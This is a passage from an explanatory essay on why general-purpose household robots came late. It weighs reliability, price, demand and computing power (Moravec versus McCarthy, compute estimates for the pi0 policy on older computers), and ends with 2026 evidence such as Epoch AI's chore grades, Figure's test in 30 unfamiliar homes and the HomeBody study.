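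This evidence suggests Moravec was roughly right. Robot bodies good enough for some chores existed well before robots could do those chores on their own, and the bodies' remaining weakness is mostly in the hands.

### A month without a mistake

A robot that can do a chore once may still fail too often to sell. Hindustan Times notes that building a robot to do a task once is much easier than building one to do it hundreds of times a day for years. Epoch AI likewise warns that a robot that seems to have mastered a task in a demonstration may be unreliable in use, and finds that robots do not yet do most household tasks commercially.

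From the late 1980s, small companies sold mobile robots that found their way by markers, such as laser-readable bar codes, and by features like walls and doorways. Many industrial customers wanted them for transport, floor cleaning and security patrols. According to Moravec, most of these customers lost interest when they realised that only expensive experts could install the robots or change their routes. Many of the robots also failed too soon. Customers routinely rejected a robot that worked perfectly for a month and then got lost, became stuck in a corner, ran over somebody's foot or fell down a staircase, but they tolerated one whose first serious problem came after six months.

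Moravec concluded that a commercial robot had to run for at least six months before it needed reprogramming or other changes. He doesn't say how many customers he based this on, and people at home may be more forgiving than factory managers. Owners accept that a robot vacuum sometimes gets stuck under a sofa, because the vacuum is cheap and does no damage there. They would probably be less patient with a $20,000 machine that broke their plates.

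Household robots need to be much more reliable than laboratory success rates suggest. If every action succeeds with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the chance of finishing a chore of *n* actions without a failure is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With 99 percent success per action, the chance of finishing a 50-action chore without a failure is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61 percent. A robot that does three such chores a day performs about 27,300 actions in six months.

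| Success per action | Chance of a 50-action chore without a failure | Expected failures in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 273 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 27 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 3 |
| 99.999% | 99.95% | 0.3 |

To have an even chance of finishing the six months without a failure, the robot could fail only about once in 39,000 actions. At the PR2's rate of 29 successes in 30, a robot would clear a table of 50 objects without a mistake about 18 percent of the time.

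The calculation is too harsh because it treats every failure as equally bad. A robot can often try again if it notices what went wrong. If it repairs nine out of ten errors, its success rate per action rises from 99 to 99.9 percent, and the share of chores finished without an unrepaired error rises from 61 to 95 percent. The French company behind the towel robot calls spotting and correcting mistakes a core part of its system. At the 99.5 percent success rate it reported, a household that gave such a robot 30 items a day would find a badly folded one about once a week. Most people could tolerate that, but not a broken glass every week.

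Some unreliability comes from the hardware. Wires that bend repeatedly eventually break, and the American robot maker Reflex wants those in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends. A finger that bends 20 times a minute for eight hours a day would reach that number in less than six years. The heat that stopped Tau's first visit was also a hardware fault, and better judgement by the robot would not have prevented it.

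The failures that Moravec describes had a different cause. Makers had perfected some robots by fixing the most frequent fault, then the next most frequent, until the machines ran for years without trouble. This worked only on routes arranged in advance. At about 10 MIPS a robot could track just a few chosen landmarks, so a shifted bar code or a blocked corridor was enough to confuse it. Moravec proposed more computing and better maps as the remedy. Poor reliability explains why a successful demonstration did not lead to a product within a year or two, but it overlaps with the other explanations of the delay, since the robots were unreliable largely because they could interpret so little of their surroundings.

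### From $1 million to $20,000

The price of robot bodies has fallen a long way. Righetti's laboratory keeps the skeleton of a humanoid that cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s, and Hindustan Times puts a comparable Chinese machine at about $50,000 today. The average price of a humanoid from Unitree, one of the largest Chinese makers, fell by 72 percent in two years, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025, though some of that drop may come from selling more small models. Other industries helped, as drones created a market for small, strong electric motors and electric cars brought better batteries.

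At $1 million, no household robot could have paid for itself. Over a five-year life, it would have cost about $23 for every hour of the day and night, before repairs, so it would have had to work without a break to compete with a human cleaner. However, laboratories bought such robots in very small numbers, and a factory that made thousands could have sold them for much less. The price of a research robot is therefore a poor guide to what a household robot would have cost if one had worked.

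Some households that pay for cleaning could already afford NEO. Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»* gives the average charge for a human cleaner in San Francisco as $85 an hour. NEO's subscription of $499 a month would buy just under six hours of cleaning at that rate, so a robot that reliably replaced an hour and a half of cleaning a week would be worth the money.

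Tau's prices are lower still, but they probably don't cover its costs. It first charged $30 for an hour with one robot, and by November it was charging $60 for a weekly visit from two. At $60 an hour, the pair would have to do only about 70 percent as much as a human cleaner to match the human's price. But if each robot costs $55,000, MarketWatch's figure, and works 3,000 paid hours before it wears out, the two cost about $37 an hour. That leaves $23 for operators, transport and repairs, which would not pay two operators in San Francisco. Tau can charge so little because it wants recordings of real homes, and Ji reports that it says so openly. Using operators in countries with lower wages might allow the price to cover the costs, as it already does for some companies' delivery robots.

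A general-purpose robot also has to compete with machines that do one thing well. In October 2026 Dyson was selling a robot that vacuums and mops for £599.99, less than a twentieth of NEO's price. In a test described in MixNews' *Дорогой робот-пылесос действительно экономит время?* (2026), it cleaned two rooms in about 20 minutes, though it missed some corners and did not always empty its own dust. The same article suggests that even this robot may not be worth buying for a small flat that takes 15 minutes a week to clean by hand. Washing machines and dishwashers already do the washing, which leaves a general-purpose robot with loading, sorting, folding and putting away, the tasks robots do worst.

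Price cannot have been the main obstacle before 2015, though. Even laboratory robots that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more could not reliably clear a table and put away the laundry. If they could have, somebody would have sold them to rich people or institutions, who often buy new products while they are still expensive. A lower price would have put those robots in more laboratories, which might have sped up research, but it would not have given families a robot that could do the housework.

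### Did people want household robots?

Household robots may have come late because too few people wanted them. Families could buy appliances or hire a cleaner, so companies may have seen no reason to spend heavily on a machine that would do the remaining housework. Moravec reports that by 1999 scores of robot start-ups had gone out of business, only a few dozen small research groups were working on mobile robots that could find their own way, and about 10,000 commercial mobile robots were in use worldwide.

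That market was weak in large part because the machines did not work well enough. The factories that turned the robots down had been eager for them beforehand. People clearly want housework done, given what they pay cleaners, and they bought robot vacuums by the million once those worked well enough. Low sales expectations may still have slowed progress by keeping investors away, but it is hard to say by how much, since nobody can observe what a better-funded field would have produced.

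Few of today's humanoid robots do housework. The research firm Counterpoint classified more than 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of 2026 as being for entertainment, data collection or research. Barclays estimated that industry used 90 percent of the 15,000 humanoids deployed in 2025. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the firms classify uses differently or the market changed sharply in a few months, but both suggest that few humanoids went to homes. Some people would also refuse a robot for reasons unrelated to its abilities. Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, told Ji that many people would never want a camera in the house.

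1X says that buyers reserved its whole first year of production, more than 10,000 robots, within five days. Each reservation required only a refundable $200 deposit, 1 percent of the robot's $20,000 price. The reservations are good evidence that thousands of people want a household robot, but much weaker evidence that they will pay full price for this one.

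## Would today's methods have run on the computers of 1999 or 2010?

Researchers argued for decades over whether slow computers or a lack of good ideas was holding robots back. Hans Moravec blamed the computers, while John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford, thought the computers were fast enough but nobody knew how to program them. Researchers can now roughly test both views by estimating how long a modern policy would take to run on an old computer, and by looking at what older methods achieve on new ones.

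In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy maintained that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if people programmed them well enough. He added that, by Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 needed 160,000 seconds, just under two days, to process a picture of a million points fully, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If only speed was missing, Moravec could have left a program running over a weekend to show that it worked. McCarthy did allow that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might include the millionfold increase in computing that Moravec wanted.

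McCarthy held to his view for the rest of his career. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), he wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". He argued that when a program needs a lot of computation to match people, its designers have not understood how to do the task efficiently.

Moravec compared computing power to engine power in flight. Building an aircraft with a weak engine is very hard, but with enough power even a shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the wings afterwards. Faster computers would likewise let researchers try impractical schemes and improve them by experiment. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he granted that existing hardware might be enough for reasoning but called the idea "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

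In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) objected that many researchers thought their programs lacked knowledge, not speed. Moravec replied that unconscious skills need both, and estimated the requirement at trillions of operations a second and terabytes of knowledge. He also conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations a second, other bottlenecks would appear. Moravec's position was therefore closer to McCarthy's than their slogans imply.

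### From pictures to half a second of movement

π0, the forerunner of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and π0.7, is a suitable policy for the test. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) built this vision-language-action model on PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model already trained on images and text from the web.

The policy receives two or three camera pictures, a written instruction and the robot's current joint angles. PaliGemma splits the pictures and words into tokens and computes how they relate to each other. The "action expert", a smaller network with 300 million parameters, uses the result to produce the next 50 movements. Each movement is a list of up to 18 numbers, enough for two six-jointed arms, two grippers, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down.

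The action expert starts from random numbers and corrects them in ten steps, a method called flow matching. During training, the researchers mix recorded movements with random noise, and the network learns which direction leads from the noise to the recorded movement. When the robot is working, each step is

*A*<sub>new</sub> = *A*<sub>old</sub> + 0.1 × *v*

where *A* is the list of movements and *v* is the direction the network predicts. Suppose the right value for one joint is 10 and the random starting value is 2. A perfect network predicts a direction of 8, and ten steps of 0.8 lead to 10.

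The random start helps when there are several good ways to move. A robot can grasp a cup from the left or from the right, but a network trained to give a single best answer may average the two and push the robot's hand into the middle of the cup. With flow matching, one random start leads to a grasp from the left and another to a grasp from the right.

The model produces 50 movements at a time, which last one second on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 25, takes new pictures and runs the model again. It does not use its cameras during each half second of movement, so it cannot react right away if a cup slips. For long chores, a second model can break an instruction such as "bus the table" into smaller ones such as "pick up the napkin".

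Each run took 73 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a graphics card sold to consumers. Encoding three pictures took 14 milliseconds, processing them with the instruction took 32, and the ten correction steps took 27. The mobile robot connected to the card over Wi-Fi, which added 13 milliseconds.

### Running it on an old computer

A network of this kind needs about two operations per parameter for each token. Three pictures of about 250 tokens each make about 750 tokens, so a model with 3 billion parameters needs about 4.5 trillion operations per run. The robot needs a new run every half second, so the computer has to do about 9 trillion operations a second.

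If one FLOP counts as one instruction, that is 9 million MIPS, or 1,800 times what Moravec allowed his universal robot in 1999. But he thought a robot would need 5 million MIPS before it could learn a skill by imitation, which is how π0 learns. His second figure is close to π0's, though partly by luck, since the operation count could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three and nobody designed π0 to use as little computing as possible.

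The table applies these figures to older machines and shows how long they would have taken to train π0, which Epoch AI estimates required 6.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in total. The speeds for 2010 are round numbers for a good graphics card and for China's Tianhe-1A, the fastest supercomputer at the end of that year.

| Computer | Operations per second | Time to plan the next half second | Time to train π0 |
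|---|---|---|---|
| PDP-10, 1976 | 1 million | 52 days | 1.9 billion years |
| High-end desktop, 1999 | 1 billion | 75 minutes | 1.9 million years |
| Graphics card, 2010 | 1 trillion | 4.5 seconds | 1,900 years |
| $6 million cluster, 2004 | 10 trillion | 0.45 seconds | 190 years |
| Fastest supercomputer, 2010 | 2.5 quadrillion | 0.002 seconds | 9 months |

Nobody could have used the robot-control model π0 in 1999, even if it had been handed to them already trained. Black and colleagues gave their robot about five minutes to fold a shirt, and the model has to run 600 times in that time. A 1999 desktop would have needed a month to do the same calculations.

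By 2010 a laboratory could have run the model, but slowly. At the speed of a graphics card of that year, the robot would have paused for 4.5 seconds after every half second of movement, adding about 45 minutes to five minutes of folding. A shirt on a table mostly stays where it is during such a pause. The model's parameters fill about 6.6 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than an ordinary card of the time could hold, so the laboratory would have had to spread them over several cards. The 2004 cluster could just about have run the model fast enough for the robot to work at full speed.

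McCarthy's weekend test would have failed with π0, since a PDP-10 would have needed 52 days to compute each half second of movement, even with enough memory. The methods behind today's best robots were therefore impractical on the computers he considered fast enough. McCarthy could still be right, because π0 is only one program that works and another may need far less computation.

### Training takes much longer

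Training a model is a far bigger obstacle than running it. Even with a complete description of π0 and all the recordings, a 2010 laboratory would have needed about nine months on the world's fastest computer to train it, assuming the computer ran at full speed throughout.

Moravec's boldest plan would not have helped much. In the 1970s he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could join a million microprocessors into one computer that did a trillion operations a second. He recalled expecting this to take about ten years and a few billion dollars. Such a machine would have been as fast as the 2010 graphics card in the table and needed 1,900 years to train π0.

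These times are too long for the robot training alone, because Epoch AI's figure includes all the computing that went into the base model. Robot training is usually a small part of the total. The largest amount of robot-specific computing in Epoch AI's sample, for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, was about a sixth of that model's total. If π0's share was similar, training it on robot recordings would have taken the 2004 cluster about 33 years. But somebody would first have had to train the base model, and its knowledge of pictures and words is a large part of what makes π0 useful.

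The older hardware could have trained smaller networks. Google and the University of California, Berkeley published a grasping system called QT-Opt in 2018, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. That would have taken the 2004 cluster 16 days, or a single 2010 graphics card a little over five months. Octo, a 2024 policy with 93 million parameters, would have taken the same cluster almost two years.

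Octo's smaller computing budget also came with worse performance. Black and colleagues trained it on their own recordings and tested it against π0 on five tasks, including folding a shirt and clearing a table. Octo did far worse than π0. A 470-million-parameter version of π0 that did not start from PaliGemma beat Octo but also fell far short of the full π0. The researchers ran only ten trials per task, but π0's lead was large.

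More computing did not guarantee a better robot, however, which supports McCarthy's view that ideas matter even when computing is plentiful. Training OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, took about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, nearly twice π0's total, but the model did much worse than π0 on the same tasks. Black and colleagues attribute this to OpenVLA's design, because it chooses one movement at a time and cannot plan a sequence of them. They had trained OpenVLA for fewer steps than π0, but a version of π0 trained for no more steps than OpenVLA also beat it.

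### Old methods on new computers

Hand-written programs have run on fast computers for years without producing a household robot. In the grasping experiments of 2015 and 2016, they performed worse than trained networks, though both ran on modern hardware. A faster computer mostly makes a hand-written program reach the same wrong answers sooner, as with the PR2's merged objects.

Programs written for one job still work best where engineers can arrange the surroundings. Rivière and Denain give the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. They also expect purpose-built automation to outperform a robot trained on a single task, unless the robot's skill transfers to new objects and places. Companies already use robots to pick items in warehouses, and roboticists estimate that these robots are more than 99 percent reliable, possibly 99.9 percent.

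This advantage does not depend much on modern computers, since factory arms welded car bodies long before 1999. Extra computing speed helps most in unpredictable surroundings, but there robots meet situations that the hand-written rules don't cover before computing speed becomes the limit.

### Folding towels, 2010 to 2026

Towel folding allows a comparison over 16 years. In 2010 a group led by Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley programmed a PR2 to fold towels it had never handled. Ness (2010) reports in *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels* that the PR2 was the first robot to do this reliably with a whole pile.

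A crumpled towel has no fixed shape to compare with a stored model, so the group had its program look for corners, which every towel has. *Cloth grasp point detection based on multiple-view geometric cues* (2010) describes how the program found them from the cloth's geometry, whatever its colour or pattern. The robot picked up a towel dropped at random on a table and photographed it from several directions. The program used the images to build a three-dimensional model and locate the corners. The robot then changed its grip several times until it could fold the towel.

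The robot took about 20 minutes to fold each towel, according to WGBH's *Robots Are Really Bad at Folding Towels* (2015). The group later cut the time to a minute and a half, after years of work that included months of staring at laundry baskets. The robot could still get stuck on a bundled-up sock or an inside-out baby suit. The 2010 version folded only towels and other rectangles, according to IEEE Spectrum's *PR2 Does the Impossible, Folds Towels*. A faster computer could have shortened the 20 minutes, but the robot would still have needed a rule for handling socks.

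By 2016 the same laboratory had begun using deep learning to help its robot tell corners from edges and judge how wrinkled the cloth was, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Deep learning helps robots perfect skills* (2016). Some of the speed-up that WGBH reported may therefore have come from learning rather than better hand-written rules.

In April 2025 the American start-up Dyna Robotics announced that a pair of arms running its DYNA-1 model had folded more than 700 napkins in 24 hours without human help. More than 99.4 percent were folded well, according to SiliconANGLE's *Dyna Robotics debuts DYNA-1 foundation model powering robots* (2025). Dyna said earlier models made errors a few hours into a shift that a person had to fix, and levelled off at about 80 percent success on difficult handling tasks.

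Robotics and Automation News (2025) gives DYNA-1's speed as 60 percent of a person's. The robot folded 700 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every two minutes, so a person would need about 75 seconds per napkin. That seems slow, even for the elaborate folds that restaurants use, so the comparison may overstate the robot's relative speed.

The towel robot from Gobano Robotics is faster. According to Popular Science, its engineers recorded people folding towels, trained the software in simulation, and then transferred the skill to the real robot. When the robot fails to fold a towel, it puts the towel back in the pile and tries again later.

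| Robot | Method | Time per item | Longest reported run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley's PR2, 2010 | Hand-written rules for finding corners | 20 minutes, later 1.5 | A pile of towels |
| π0, 2024 | Pretrained model, then practice on laundry | Up to 5 minutes per garment | Five garments |
| DYNA-1, 2025 | Pretrained model | About 2 minutes per napkin | 24 hours |
| LG's CLOiD, 2026 | AI-enabled home robot | 30 seconds, with the towel already laid out | Short demonstration |
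| Gobano, 2026 | Human examples, then simulated practice | 68 percent of a worker's output | 18 hours |

The items and folds differ, so the times are only a rough guide. By 2015 the PR2 folded a towel faster than DYNA-1 later folded a napkin. The clearest progress is in endurance and the range of clothes a robot can handle. Dyna's robots now fold laundry in hotels and laundries for up to 16 hours a day, according to the German news site Heise. In its 2024 tests, π0 had to pull crumpled shirts and shorts of several sizes out of a bin, a task the rules for rectangles could not have covered.

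A laboratory with the computers of 1999 could have run the PR2's corner-finding program, though more slowly, but it could not have run π0 in any useful way. Robots therefore did not need faster computers to fold towels alone, but they probably did to fold a whole basket of laundry.

### Could anyone have tried the ideas sooner?

A researcher in 2010 would have had to work out the design of π0, which takes many experiments. Black and colleagues compared versions with and without pretraining, large and small models, and short and long training. A laboratory that needed nine months on the world's fastest computer for a single attempt could not have made such comparisons. McCarthy's weekend test leaves out the computing needed for these experiments, because it covers only whether a finished program runs slowly.

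In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec imagined firing all but ten of a thousand researchers and giving each of the ten a $10 million supercomputer. By his model, the computing needed for human-level intelligence would then be available six years sooner. He still doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error, since discoveries depend partly on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

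Specialized computers did not overcome the shortage of computing power either. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot mapping program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS, only twice the speed of his desktop workstation, because the processors exchanged data too slowly. In his experience, specialized computers for robot vision took about five years to become usable, by which time ordinary computers offered the same power for less money.

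Cheaper computing also lets people test ideas without a robot. Maitin-Shepard, the towel paper's lead author, told TechNewsWorld that much robotics work could be done in simulators and that anyone could use the one Willow Garage had made for the PR2. A student could test a grasp in software before trying it on a PR2, which few universities owned.

Even experienced roboticists misjudge what a method can do until someone tests it. Benjie Holson designed his tests for humanoids to be too hard for robots that have only cameras and simple grippers. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he admits that he "wildly underestimated" them. Physical Intelligence's robots learned from demonstrations to turn a key and spread peanut butter without force sensing. Nobody could have run that experiment in 1999, so a researcher who dismissed learning from demonstration had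 little chance of finding out that it worked.

Computing power is not enough without the right kind of training, and knowledge of text and pictures evidently does not replace practice at moving an arm. The AI company Anthropic found that general-purpose AI models handle objects far better when they work through a vision-language-action policy than when they control the robot directly. The policy usually did better still on its own, although the strongest general models helped with tasks it could not do alone.

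Slow computers seem to have held back general policies until about 2019. In October of that year DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, became the first model on Epoch AI's list whose training used more computing than π0's. A rich company could have paid for π0's training from then on, but π0 appeared five years later. Part of the delay was because two methods π0 uses had not yet been published. Researchers published flow matching in 2022 and, in 2023, a way to plan a run of movements at once for delicate two-handed tasks. Collecting recordings probably took much of the remaining time.

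For grasping alone, the computing limit eased much earlier. The 2004 cluster could have trained QT-Opt, a 2018 system, in 16 days. But clusters like that were not available for robotics, and finding a network that worked would have taken many such runs. A robotics group with a few graphics cards could probably have begun these experiments around 2010, if it had expected them to work and had the recordings.

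## What can household robots do without help in 2026, and what is forecast now?

Most of the limits that held robots back in 1999 have eased. A consumer graphics card can run a policy such as π0 more than ten times a second, and cheap depth cameras have been on sale since 2010. Training from some robots is also easier to reuse on others. According to *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), Physical Intelligence opened a trial service for outside developers in October 2026. Developers upload recordings from their own robots, adapt the company's latest models on its computers and run the result over the internet, much as James Kuffner had proposed in 2010. They still have to record some practice on their robots, but no longer need a large computer to build on what other robots have learned.

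Slow computers, poor cameras and weak connections don't seem to fully explain the delay, because all three have improved and few homes yet have a general-purpose robot that does housework.

### Six chores in February 2026

In a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain examined what robots could do on their own. They chose 14 tasks, six of them household chores, and defined what would count as doing each one. For each task, they judged the best robot of any shape on its reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with places and objects that were not in its training. They left out robots that follow a fixed script or that a person steers. Much of their evidence came from companies' own demonstrations, which are often short, heavily edited clips.

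They gave each task one of five grades. At the "early research stage", robots have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means robots have some of the skills, but only under severe restrictions. "Validated in lab" means robots have most of the skills and are reasonably reliable in controlled surroundings. In a "pilot deployment", robots do the task in real places on a small scale. In a "production deployment", they do it commercially, safely and well enough to be worth the money.

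| Chore | Grade | Best evidence | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95 percent success on T-shirts and shorts, 75 percent on harder items such as jeans | Commercial use on a family's full range of clothes |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Putting things away and making beds in unfamiliar homes | Reliable success at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loading and unloading a dishwasher, wiping counters | Small cutlery, and one robot that does the whole job |
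| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Dropping a bag into an outdoor bin, carrying one out of a building | Lifting the bag out of an indoor bin and closing it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Picking up a watering can, walking to a plant and pouring | Keeping water off the leaves and floor, and new kinds of plant |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Grilling meat, making a sandwich or an omelette | Pasta, salad, and learning a new recipe from a few examples |

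No chore reached the pilot stage. Laundry came closest, partly because Physical Intelligence's π0.6 had folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. Dyna's robots had also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten businesses in three months, 99 percent of them to an acceptable quality. Rivière and Denain did not count this as a pilot of household laundry because a business's towels are all alike, unlike a family's clothes.

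Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on recordings from about 104 homes. In tidying tests in new homes, it did nearly as well as a comparison model trained in those same homes. Training in enough different homes can apparently substitute for training in the home where the robot will work.

The grades depend a good deal on how Rivière and Denain defined the chores. A laundry robot could take ten times as long as a person, and its folding only had to satisfy an average owner. A cooking robot had to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Rivière and Denain admit that they set a harder standard for cooking than for assembling furniture, which got the same grade. Cooking would probably have scored higher if the robot had only had to make a sandwich.

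### Why they blame transfer

Rivière and Denain think that a useful household robot differs from a good demonstration in transfer, the ability to apply a skill to unfamiliar objects and rooms. Families buy new pans, change the duvet and move the sofa, and they don't want to retrain a robot each time. Physical Intelligence's robot could unlock a door and a lockbox with a key, but it lined up the key without looking at the keyhole. It had probably learned those particular locks, so the demonstration is weak evidence that it could open a buyer's front door.

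The same problem arises with a single appliance. A robot that can load an empty dishwasher may not manage one that is nearly full, and fresh sauce comes off a plate more easily than dried sauce. Rivière and Denain found no tests that varied these conditions. They contrast household robots with delivery robots, which only have to travel and already bring people food in several cities. A robot can be ten centimetres off course without harm when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass.

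They do not think speed is the main problem, although most robots are three to ten times slower than people. An owner who is out all day may not care whether the laundry takes half an hour or three hours. They also expect a robot that could fold laundry and clean with better than 90 percent reliability to find a large market, even at about $20,000. Moravec thought industrial customers demanded six months without serious trouble, which is a much higher standard.

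They make a persuasive case that robots struggle to transfer skills to new settings, but they don't identify the cause. A robot may fail in a new kitchen because it was trained on recordings from too few kitchens, because its network is too small to learn from all the recordings, or because it cannot feel what it is holding. Transfer is also not the only problem, since robots that had practised on jeans still failed to fold them a quarter of the time.

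### One percent of the computing

Epoch AI has measured how much computing goes into training robot models. It collected 26 models that researchers had tested on real objects and fitted a trend line to the 14 that were among the five largest when released. It did the same for the largest AI models of any kind. On 6 August 2025 the robot line stood at about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, roughly 1 percent of the general line's value of about 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

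The training computation of robot models grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2018, while that of the largest general models grew about 5-fold, so the robot models were not catching up. The robot figure is rough, with Epoch AI's 90 percent range running from a quarter of the central estimate to five times that estimate.

Google, NVIDIA and Meta appear on both lists, so several of the laboratories behind the robot models had far more computing than they used for robots. Epoch AI concludes that they could not use more of it productively, probably because robot data were scarce and perhaps because of the hardware. Its evidence about data comes from conversations with robotics experts and public comments, and is weaker than its measurements. If Epoch AI is right, a laboratory that found enough data could quickly use a hundred times as much computing, and progress might then speed up.

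The computing needed to run a model may still have limited rich laboratories in 2025, although the computing needed to train one did not. π0.7 has only about 4.9 billion parameters, according to The Decoder. On a consumer graphics card, a model a hundred times as large as π0 would take about seven seconds to plan its next movements, far too long for a robot that needs new instructions every half second. The model would have to run on a much larger computer, probably outside the house.

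### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Much better evidence on whether robots' skills transfer to new homes arrived in September 2026. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its robots tidy the living rooms, fold towels and make beds, according to Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. Figure had collected no data in these homes and did not adjust its new model, Helix 2.5, from one to the next. Its previous model could unload a dishwasher but relied on recordings from the places where it would later work.

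Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) describes the strict rules of Figure's test. In the living room, the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with a minute allowed for each. It had three minutes to fold a towel so that the four corners lay within about an inch of one another. On the bed, it had to leave the pillows and both corners of the duvet in the top third, with the cloth smooth. Figure fixed the scoring before the test and gave no credit for half-finished work. An attempt failed if a person stepped in for safety.

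The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56 percent, according to the Russian commentator Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. Figure also tested a second version of the model, with the same design and trained on the same recordings of the three chores, all made in other places. The only difference was that this version had not first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people in daily life. It succeeded about 9 percent of the time.

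This is the closest anyone has come to a controlled test of the data explanation, and the effect was large. But training on Index also takes a great deal of computing, so the test cannot separate the effect of data from that of computing. It also does not show that a robot can do whatever chore it is given in an unfamiliar house, because the robots had practised all three chores elsewhere.

With a success rate of 56 percent for the whole job, the robot did most of the parts correctly. If it tidied living rooms at that rate, and failures on each of 14 toys were independent, it would handle each toy correctly about 96 percent of the time. But a household would want more than one chore done, and at 56 percent each, the chance that the robot tidies the living room, folds the towels and makes the bed without a failure is about 18 percent.

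Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that a product would have to be nearly perfect and cope with children, pets, stairs, fragile things and hot appliances. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure itself says general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

Figure now has a great deal of data and is buying computing to train on it. More than 86,000 people a week record their everyday activities for Index with a phone app or wearable cameras, adding about a million hours of video every 20 days. Wallstreetcn reports that the company has committed $3.5 billion to computing for training Helix. If Figure can use that much data, the data shortage that Epoch AI found in 2025 is easing for at least this company, and computing may soon limit it again.

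### A general model in an unfamiliar kitchen

In many humanoids, a general AI model interprets the instruction, a trained policy turns it into movement commands, and a controller keeps the body balanced while it carries them out. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University and the California Institute of Technology asked whether the trained policy is still necessary. They tried to avoid any new training by giving OpenAI's general model GPT Astra control of a Unitree G1 humanoid through a small library of skills: walking to a place, picking something up, putting it down, opening a drawer and taking something out of it.

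The robot first explores the kitchen, collecting video, depth pictures and laser scans while Astra chooses where it should stand and look. Astra uses this data to build a simulated copy of the room, so it can reason about things the robot can no longer see. When an instruction arrives, Astra picks a skill and a target, checks the result, and tries again or changes its plan if something has gone wrong.

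In one task the researchers told the robot to gather all the coffee bags in the middle and throw away the milk and orange juice cartons that had gone bad. In the other, a person asked for forgotten medicine, which was in a closed drawer. The robot had not been trained in that kitchen. It used pictures it had saved while exploring to find the drawer, opened it, handed over the medicine and threw out a carton with its other hand.

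People had to write out the steps of RoboEarth's recipe for serving a drink in advance. HomeBody's general model works out the steps itself, even from a vague request, but the robot still needs ready-made skills, as RoboEarth's robots did. HomeBody therefore removes much of the work of planning a chore, but handling objects is about as hard as it was. Two tasks in one kitchen are also too few to show how often it would fail. The researchers' video of the robot taking an object from a drawer plays at 4 to 14 times real speed.

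General models did worse in some tests without a trained policy, which suggests that this middle layer is still useful when the handling is difficult. Anthropic adds that newer models are better at recognising when the policy's next movement will fail, and less likely to accept its suggestions indiscriminately.

Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the Californian robotics laboratory Pantograph, is optimistic because of the progress of general models. He told Hindustan Times that once a robot can perform individual acts of dexterity reliably, it will already have the intelligence to string them together into complex tasks. HomeBody supports his claim about intelligence, but roboticists have been trying to achieve reliable dexterity since the 1960s.

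### The grades in December

The newer results strengthen some of the February grades but don't clearly overturn any. Figure's test in 30 rented homes is much better evidence of transfer than Rivière and Denain had for tidying, but it isn't a deployment, so tidying stays at "validated in lab".

Laundry is the task closest to earning a higher grade. A company that works with Physical Intelligence now uses robots to fold T-shirts, long-sleeved shirts, shorts and trousers of many sizes for customers in laundromats and homes. Its remote specialists step in when a fold goes wrong, and the company treats a fall in interventions as progress. This could generously be called a pilot deployment, but it does not strictly qualify because the grades apply to robots that work without human control.

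Robots have also shown more of the skills needed for cooking. Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers* describes the SeeLight S1, a two-armed robot on wheels from the Chinese start-up GigaAI, which chops vegetables and fries eggs in demonstrations. Another Chinese company, UniX AI, reports that its Panther robot has prepared breakfast, made beds and cleaned in ordinary homes without staging, according to R&D World's *UniX AI’s new robot can tackle your household chores*. Neither demonstration shows a robot learning a new recipe from a few examples. Cooking got its low grade mainly because robots lacked that skill, so the grade stands. The grade for taking out the trash also stands, because HomeBody threw away cartons but did not empty a bin.

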